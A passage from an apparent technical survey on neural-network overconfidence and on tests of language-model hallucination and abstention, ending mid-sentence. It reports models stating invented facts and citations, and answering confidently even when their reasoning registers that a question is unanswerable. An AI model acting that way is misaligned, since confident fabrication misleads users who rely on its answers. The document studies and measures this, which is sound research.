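The first term is the usual loss on labelled pictures. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image and $u$ is any image whose pixels each differ from those of $Z$ by at most 0.3. At every training step, a gradient search looks for the $u$ with the highest confidence, and the network then learns to lower its confidence on that image.

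The table gives average confidence for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The altered noise comes from a stronger version of the same search, with 200 steps instead of 40.

| Images tested | Ordinary training | Noise added | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
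| CIFAR-100 pictures | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Neither method made the classifier less accurate. Training on plain noise made the network less confident on plain noise, but a short search still found similar images that it classified with high confidence. ACET prevented this, at least within the neighbourhoods used in training. Nobody reran Nguyen and colleagues' unrestricted search on a network trained with ACET. That search had still fooled a digit classifier after 15 rounds of retraining.

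Both methods also lowered confidence on house numbers, which neither network had seen in training, but not on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pictures are much like the training data, and noise is of little use for separating familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. The task is easier with digits. The *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away”* reports that a digit classifier with ordinary training had up to 99.60% confidence on grey photographs of animals and vehicles, and that ACET cut this maximum to 40.41%.

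A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It also rose on MNIST, to about $3\times10^{15}$, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Averaging over plausible weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian treatment averages the predictions of all these sets, counting the more plausible ones more heavily. When their predictions disagree on an unfamiliar input, the average is less confident, as in an ensemble.

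Averaging over every weight in a network is expensive. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that averaging over the last layer alone is enough to cap the confidence of a two-category classifier. They describe the last layer's weights by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $\phi$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input, the average confidence is approximately $\sigma(|z|)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and

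$$z = \frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

The numerator is the ordinary score. The denominator contains the variance of that score, and far from the data it grows as fast as the numerator, so their ratio levels off. In the limit, the confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain.

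Take a single feature with value $t$ and a weight whose mean is 2. If the weight is fixed at 2, the confidence is 88% at $t = 1$ and practically 100% at $t = 10$. If the weight has a standard deviation of 1, it is 84% at $t = 1$ and 96% at $t = 10$, and it never exceeds about 96%. A standard deviation of 2 lowers this limit to 83%, but also lowers the confidence at $t = 1$ to 78%.

So a bound can exist and still be far too high, and lowering it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues control this trade-off with one number, the variance assumed for the weights before training. They chose it to give high confidence on familiar pictures and low confidence on random noise. The method needs no retraining. With two categories, and under the approximation above, it also leaves every label unchanged, because the average confidence is 50% exactly where the original confidence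 was 50%.

In one test, the team trained a classifier on the two CIFAR-10 categories that are hardest to tell apart, then gave it noise images multiplied by 100. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the 50% of a blind guess between two categories. On familiar test pictures, it fell from 96.3% to 76.4%.

The proof covers only two categories, and experiments with more gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method cut the confidence of a ten-category CIFAR-10 classifier from 98.7% to 17.4%. The digit classifier's confidence stayed at 99.9%, and treating all its layers, which takes more computation, lowered it to 55.6%. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar pictures of ordinary brightness. The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on house numbers dropped from 62.5% to 45.9%, but its AUROC for telling them from familiar pictures rose only from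 0.958 to 0.964. The word "fixes" in the paper's title is accurate for extreme inputs and two categories, but too strong for the unfamiliar inputs that a deployed classifier usually receives.

### Whether a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate detector to reject unfamiliar inputs. But the detector normally learns only from familiar examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when such training can succeed in principle.

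They call a pair of distributions, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs, a domain. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm $A$, given $n$ familiar examples $S$, gets ever closer to the best available detector as $n$ grows:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R_D(h)\bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

Here $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of detector $h$ in domain $D$, and the same sequence $\epsilon(n)$ must work for every domain in the collection. Ordinary classification has guarantees of this kind that hold for every distribution. But Fang and colleagues proved that no detection algorithm succeeds if the collection contains all domains, except in the trivial case where there is only one way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

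To see why, take the extreme case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs look exactly alike, and suppose a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is unfamiliar. A detector that accepts everything is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and one that rejects everything is wrong with probability $1-\alpha$, so the first is best when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the second is best when $\alpha$ is 0.9. The training examples are all familiar and can't be used to estimate $\alpha$, so no algorithm can make the best choice in both cases. The same problem arises, less severely, whenever the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

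Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also proved impossibility results for detectors that rank inputs without choosing a cut-off, even though AUROC, which measures ranking, doesn't depend on $\alpha$. These results appear in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of the work.

Even if unfamiliar inputs never coincide with familiar ones, detection can still be unlearnable, because a finite set of examples is compatible with many different boundaries between the two. For detectors based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 7,000 digits. A guarantee that relies on that number being finite may be of no practical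 use.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic because detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may vary by domain, without a common limit. Even then, the absence of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ always separates the two kinds of input.

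The algorithm for this case accepts an input only if no domain compatible with the examples could make that input unfamiliar. Here, those are the inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. If inputs are single numbers, the gap $\tau$ is 1, and the examples are 2 and 3.5, it accepts everything from 1 to 4.5. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, the same number of examples is enough for every domain. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar guarantees without a gap when the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly.

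These assumptions are plausible for distinguishing digits from photographs of animals, but much less so for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The guarantee also depends on the distance measure. In raw pixels, two photographs of the same cat can be further apart than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, so practical detectors usually measure distance between a network's internal features. They would then accept an input that produces familiar features, such as a "baseball" made only of red stitching. The guarantee also requires many examples, because the number of balls of radius $\tau$ needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

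### The argument against added uncertainty estimates

Rocha and colleagues argue more broadly that attaching detectors, ensembles or other uncertainty estimates to a finished network cannot work in general, because whether the training data settle a question depends on which rules one is willing to consider.

Their argument starts from the premise that a model can be relied on for unfamiliar inputs only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. The formula $x^2$ has the same structure as squaring, so it is right however far an input is from the training data. A ReLU network trained on examples of squaring approximates the curve with short straight lines joined end to end, which fit well between the examples but go wrong beyond them.

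To test what this means for uncertainty, they used the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The training data were 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4 units away. The function repeats whenever $u = x^2+y^2$ increases by $2\pi$. At a distance of 2.92, for example, $u$ is about 8.53, and the function has the same value as at $u = 2.25$, which the training data cover. At a distance of 2.45, $u$ is about 6, and no training point has a $u$ that differs from this by a multiple of $2\pi$. So anyone who knows that the function repeats can use the data to find its value at the more distant point but not at the nearer one. This method gives the value at 56.3% of the test points.

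A search over formulas recovered the function almost exactly. An ensemble of six neural networks failed on both groups of test points, with average errors of 4.43 on the settled ones and 4.21 on the others, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of their error. Distance from the training data and disagreement within the ensemble were both higher for the settled points, so both were worse than chance at identifying which questions the data could answer (AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.67 in the wrong direction).

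The argument assumes that an exact rule generated the data and that this rule is among those being considered. If we don't assume that the function repeats, the training data leave its value open at every distant point, so abstaining on all of them is correct. The 56.3% figure also depends on assuming only that the function repeats, since anyone who accepts the whole formula can answer every test point. For questions such as whether a skin photograph shows melanoma, there may be no short exact rule.

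The experiment also measures something different from what a user of the network needs. The ensemble was badly wrong on both groups, so a distance detector that rejected all the ensemble's answers on distant inputs would have served the user well. The low disagreement is more worrying, because it means several networks can share the same error and look confident together. That supports a narrower conclusion, close to that of Fang and colleagues, that no added estimate is reliable for every kind of data. An estimate can still be useful for a particular kind of shift, as the last-layer method is for extreme noise.

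### Why pretrained language models guess

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The models lacked the fact, but the question's wording is ordinary, so it isn't far from the training data in the sense of the ReLU theorem. Kalai and colleagues proved a result for this situation by comparing the task of producing a valid text with that of recognising one.

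Their proof concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. They assume that this text contains no errors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The training text follows a distribution $p$, and the model's output follows a distribution $\hat p$. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text in $\mathcal{E}$.

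The recognition task uses a mixture in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for it, by calling a text valid if $\hat p$ is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and an error otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the mixture that it misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Then

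$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the mixture. The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with dates. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the probabilities that the training distribution $p$ and the model $\hat p$ give to texts above the threshold, those with $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$.

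The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Each erroneous text above the threshold adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the misclassification rate, and the model produces it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is over twice as much. The classifier wrongly rejects valid texts below the threshold. If these make up a share $b$ of the training text, the model must give texts below the threshold a total probability of at least $b - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this total, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and errors account for the rest.

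For example, a person's birthday has 365 possible dates, and we can assume for now that the only valid text is the right date. A model that has not seen this birthday in training gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so when the model is used as a classifier, it labels every date an error and misclassifies half the mixture. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

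Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration. It requires only that the model's text resemble the training text in one respect, not that the model's confidence match its accuracy. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If $\delta$ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by some factor, and adjusting the rest so that the total stays at one, would improve the model's predictions. Training should make that improvement in any model flexible enough to represent it.

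### Facts that appear once

A model can avoid some errors, such as misspellings, by learning the pattern that valid text follows. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those that appear in its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how often a question will concern a fact missing from that text. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates the probability that the next question concerns a missing fact.

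Call this share sr. With a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect a calibrated pretrained model to make errors on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The correction for $N$ can be large. With $\delta$ at zero, a billion examples give a bound of 19%, but a million give only about 8%.

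The errors concern facts that never appear in the training data. A model could memorise the facts that appear once, so it need not get those wrong, and their number matters only because it indicates how common the unseen facts are. The supplementary information to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the example of an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random when it answers other questions. It is perfectly calibrated in the required sense, and its error rate is almost as low as the bound allows.

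The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be worded only one way and is drawn at random, independently of the others. It also assumes that training examples and later questions come from the same distribution. Real pretraining meets neither assumption exactly, so Kalai and colleagues expect the true error rate to be higher. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship.

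The bound is uninformative for national capitals, which appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references usually appear several times too, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors can come from limitations of the model itself. Their clearest example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it cannot use earlier context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so when both are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

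### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid text, so a model that always gives this answer makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because $\delta$ becomes large. In the birthday example, if the training text always states a date and the model always abstains, the model puts all its probability on a text that never occurs in training. Then $\delta$ is 1 and the lower bound is negative.

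Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not solve the problem on its own. If 70% of the birthday questions in that text are answered with a date and the rest with "I don't know", a calibrated model could answer in the same proportions for people it has never read about, and nearly all of its dates would be wrong. To avoid these errors, it must abstain on such questions more often than the 30% in its training text, and so depart from the distribution it learned in pretraining.

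Later training can produce that departure, so Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has been through it to be poorly calibrated in their sense. Its stated confidence can still match its accuracy, which is the kind of calibration that matters to a user. The proof therefore explains why guessing is the natural result of pretraining alone. Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the persistence of guessing in finished models on tests that score a guess above an abstention.

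## Tests of language models on questions they cannot answer

Whether an assistant still guesses depends on post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, and only tests can show whether it does. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were fairly well calibrated when prompted for the probability that an answer was correct. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that calibration got worse after post-training. Both measurements mainly used questions with known answers, so they don't show what an assistant does when it lacks the knowledge or when no answer exists.

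### Questions with no definite answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, along with ordinary answerable questions. Some of the first group have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training data end. Others leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the team mostly took problems from standard tests and deleted everything before the final question.

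A response counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, pointed out the problem or answered only part of the question. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A small language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models' scores are unreliable.

The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all in one set of famous unknowns to almost none in a set of medical questions with missing information. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

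Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It was lower even on mathematics, which reasoning training emphasises. When the team let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

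Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reasoning training discourages abstention. This training typically rewards answers that a program can check, so an abstention receives no more reward than an error, and guessing is always worthwhile. They found some support in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. The first two stages increased abstention on most kinds of question, and the stage that rewarded checkable answers then reduced it.

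Some of the team's results suggest that the models often detect that a question is unanswerable and answer anyway, although the team describes the problem as an inability to reason about uncertainty. The models' intermediate steps often included doubts, but the models then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. They also abstained more, with little loss of precision, when an instruction listed the situations that call for abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

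In later models, reasoning does not always reduce abstention. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports recall on AbstentionBench of 44% for the reasoning model o3 and 53% for its successor, GPT-5 with reasoning, which means that GPT-5 still answered nearly half the questions it should have declined. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The effect probably depends on how a developer trains the reasoning.

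### Questions about missing images

OpenAI took questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and removed all the charts. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9% of the time.

GPT-5 improved after training on very similar cases, in which OpenAI removed important content, including images, from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The 9% result shows that such training can work, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of missing information. GPT-5's much smaller gain on AbstentionBench is consistent with this interpretation.

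The next models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) separates prompts with strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", from prompts with lenient rules. On the strict prompts, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer 34.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time. On the lenient ones, the rate rose from 34.1% to 54%. (The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable, because OpenAI had counted deceptive responses in the earlier test and attempted answers in this one.)

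OpenAI attributes part of the increase to a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, since a model that may only output an integer cannot report that the chart is missing. That conflict can't explain the 20-point rise on lenient prompts. Over the same period, the share of real ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI's monitors classified as deceptive fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. This category includes invented facts and overconfident answers. GPT-5.2 was therefore better than GPT-5.1 on ordinary requests but worse when an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues found the same fault in leading models from several companies.

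### Invented terms and names

A question about something that does not exist is easy to mark, because any definite information in the answer must be made up. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test of such questions from 62,411 invented concepts. About 37,000 are technical terms, made by replacing words in real terms with other words or blends of words, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". The rest are names of things such as events and creative works, made by recombining parts of real names, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any concept that appeared in a collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

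Six small open models answered as though a nonexistent concept were real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The difference was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, whose error rate on invented terms was 3% for questions about existence and 35% for questions about meaning. A question such as "What does X mean?" presupposes that X exists, and models tend to answer as though it does, even when they would answer that it doesn't if asked directly.

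Error rates differed greatly, even between small general-purpose models. Across the whole test, Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was 7.3% and Gemma 3 12B's was 73.3%. In the Qwen 3 family, errors generally became less common as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then more common at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of one model made errors on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the original, but a legal version of another made errors on 90% of questions about legal terms, compared with 64% for the original.

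Some of the low error rates reflect general caution. Llama 3.1 8B and the other models that most often rejected invented concepts also declined to answer more questions about real ones. Models can also make errors while declining to answer. Jung and Gonen found false or invented claims about related matters in 11 of the 64 such responses they checked.

The scoring may be too strict for some terms. "Levamisole dermatitis" is an invented term, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a person could sensibly take the phrase to mean a skin reaction to the drug. The judge accepts a response that breaks a term into parts and guesses its meaning, but it counts a definition stated as fact as a hallucination, even if it is the obvious reading.

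Jung and Gonen think that how models respond to invented concepts is evidence of how they respond to obscure real ones, where wrong answers are more likely to matter. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.755) and weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). In contrast, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more readily on invented artworks and research papers than on obscure real ones.

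These findings are compatible. Models that often decline questions about invented concepts also tend to decline questions about rare facts, but the overall rates can still differ. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item appears in the training data a few times, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one never appears. If so, tests with invented concepts can help rank models but may underestimate their error rates on rare facts.

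### Hard factual questions and the penalty for guessing

Tests that don't penalise guessing can hide large differences between models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that the small model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong without web search. Its successor, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined most of the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

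Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed a test that penalises errors. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without web search, and the instructions tell them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model abstains $a$ times, then

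$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\quad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer. This is the case $L = 1$ of the earlier rule for answering, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

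The most accurate model can also be among the most prone to guess. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had the highest accuracy, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, found that larger models tend to be more accurate but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Learning more facts reduces the number of questions a model fails, but does not necessarily make it less likely to guess on the rest.

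The table compares three models from late 2025 with two from the current version of the test, v1.1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
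| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The third and fourth columns, Haiku's net score, Fable's hallucination rate and Carbon's accuracy are approximate values calculated from other figures that Artificial Analysis publishes. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

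When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The true improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because v1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

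Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. Gemini 4 Argon, from the same family, has the lowest rate in the v1.1 table, at 4%. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model in the table, but it gave a wrong answer to roughly two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. Excluding partly correct answers, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's.

Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable scores higher, 68 to 59. If an error loses three times as many points as a correct answer gains, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Their scores are equal when an error loses roughly half as many points as a correct answer gains, so Carbon is the better choice for most uses where people rely on the answers without checking them. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway might prefer Fable.

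Both of the benchmark's main measures can mislead when used alone. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch but gave more wrong answers than right ones. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth out of 36. The models were also told to abstain when unsure, which most users don't ask for, so the scores may be better than the same models would achieve in an ordinary conversation without web search.

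### Detailed answers over several turns

Most of these tests ask one short question at a time, but people often want detailed answers and ask follow-up questions. HalluHard, the main benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge looks for the source and reads it in full where possible.

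A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The rate is the share of checked claims that fail, except in programming, where it is the share of responses containing at least one error such as an invented package or function.

Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning at 53.8%. Web search reduced these rates to 30.2% and 38.2%. It was most effective against invented or wrongly described sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus's claims with such sources from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. An answer with a working link to a real paper can look well supported even when the paper does not support it.

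A true claim fails if the cited paper does not contain it, so these rates don't mean that 60% of what Opus wrote was false. Giving precise citations from memory is unusually hard. The judge also makes mistakes. Its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators about 88% of the time.

On legal questions, errors became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response appeared again later, which suggests that models treat their own earlier errors as established facts. In programming conversations, errors became less common, probably because the requests went from broad to narrow, such as fixing a single function.

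On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that models tend to write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which creates more opportunities for error.

### Errors on easy questions

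Models also make mistakes on questions that they can usually answer. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of 544 simple prompts, some with pictures (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related tasks, and the team ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

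The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts, they passed only 85.8% of the families of related prompts on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Missing knowledge can't explain most of these failures, because the top five models solved every family at least once when given several attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Users can easily miss errors of this kind, because they might check an answer about an obscure court case but see no reason to check a count of coffee mugs.

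The test exaggerates how often models fail easy questions. The team built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, and preferred prompts where failure would look absurd. A random sample of equally simple questions would probably produce fewer errors.

### Kinds of question that the tests leave out

Every benchmark of this sort tests a kind of question already known to be a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues say that their six kinds of question are not exhaustive. Once a kind is known, developers can train models to recognise it, as OpenAI did with missing images. The score may then improve without the model getting better at recognising other questions it cannot answer. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues retrained a classifier on fooling images, it learned the general look of one generator's pictures.

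Developers might also train on the test questions themselves, by accident or on purpose. About a tenth of AA-Omniscience's original questions are public, and the rest are secret. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on the two groups had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence against such training. PhantomBench reduces the risk by letting anyone generate new concepts with its procedure. But secret or newly generated questions of a familiar kind don't test how a model handles an unfamiliar kind.

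Most of the tests also leave out web search, which many chatbots now use by default. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots reject invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect it to help less with rare real terms, because a search may return a few results that the model misinterprets. Privacy rules can also prevent its use in places such as hospitals. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots under conditions closer to everyday use.

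## Measuring uncertainty from inside the model and by repeated sampling

The tests described so far score only what a model writes. A model may write a confident guess even when its token probabilities or activations show that the guess is unreliable. Researchers have looked for better signals in these internal values, and in how much a model's answer changes when they ask the same question again. These signals often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, though most of the evidence comes from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

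### Token probabilities and P(True)

The measure that takes the least extra computation is the average probability of a response's tokens, since the model already computes those probabilities. However, this average depends on the wording as well as the facts.

Reasoning models add another difficulty, because most of their tokens belong to intermediate steps. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.655 over the whole response and only 0.622 over the final answer. The final answer's score is probably lower because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then, so the answer's tokens are likely whether or not the reasoning was sound.

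P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues' work on calibration, has the model judge its own answer. The model first writes several candidate answers. It then gets a new prompt that lists them, repeats the most likely one and offers two choices, (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to "a". This can be more informative than the written verdict, since a model may write "true" in two cases but give it a probability of 95% in one and 55% in the other.

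### Agreement between repeated answers

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. These answers tend to agree more when the model has learned the fact than when it is guessing. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the one given to the user. Numbers are easy to compare, but sentences are harder because they can express the same fact in many ways.

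Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, handle this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers to a question. A language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

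The standard version calculates $P(c)$ from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group instead. It requires only the text of the answers and works about as well.

Suppose someone asks where a minor local official was born. Of ten sampled answers, six mean Leeds, three mean Bradford and one means York. The entropy is

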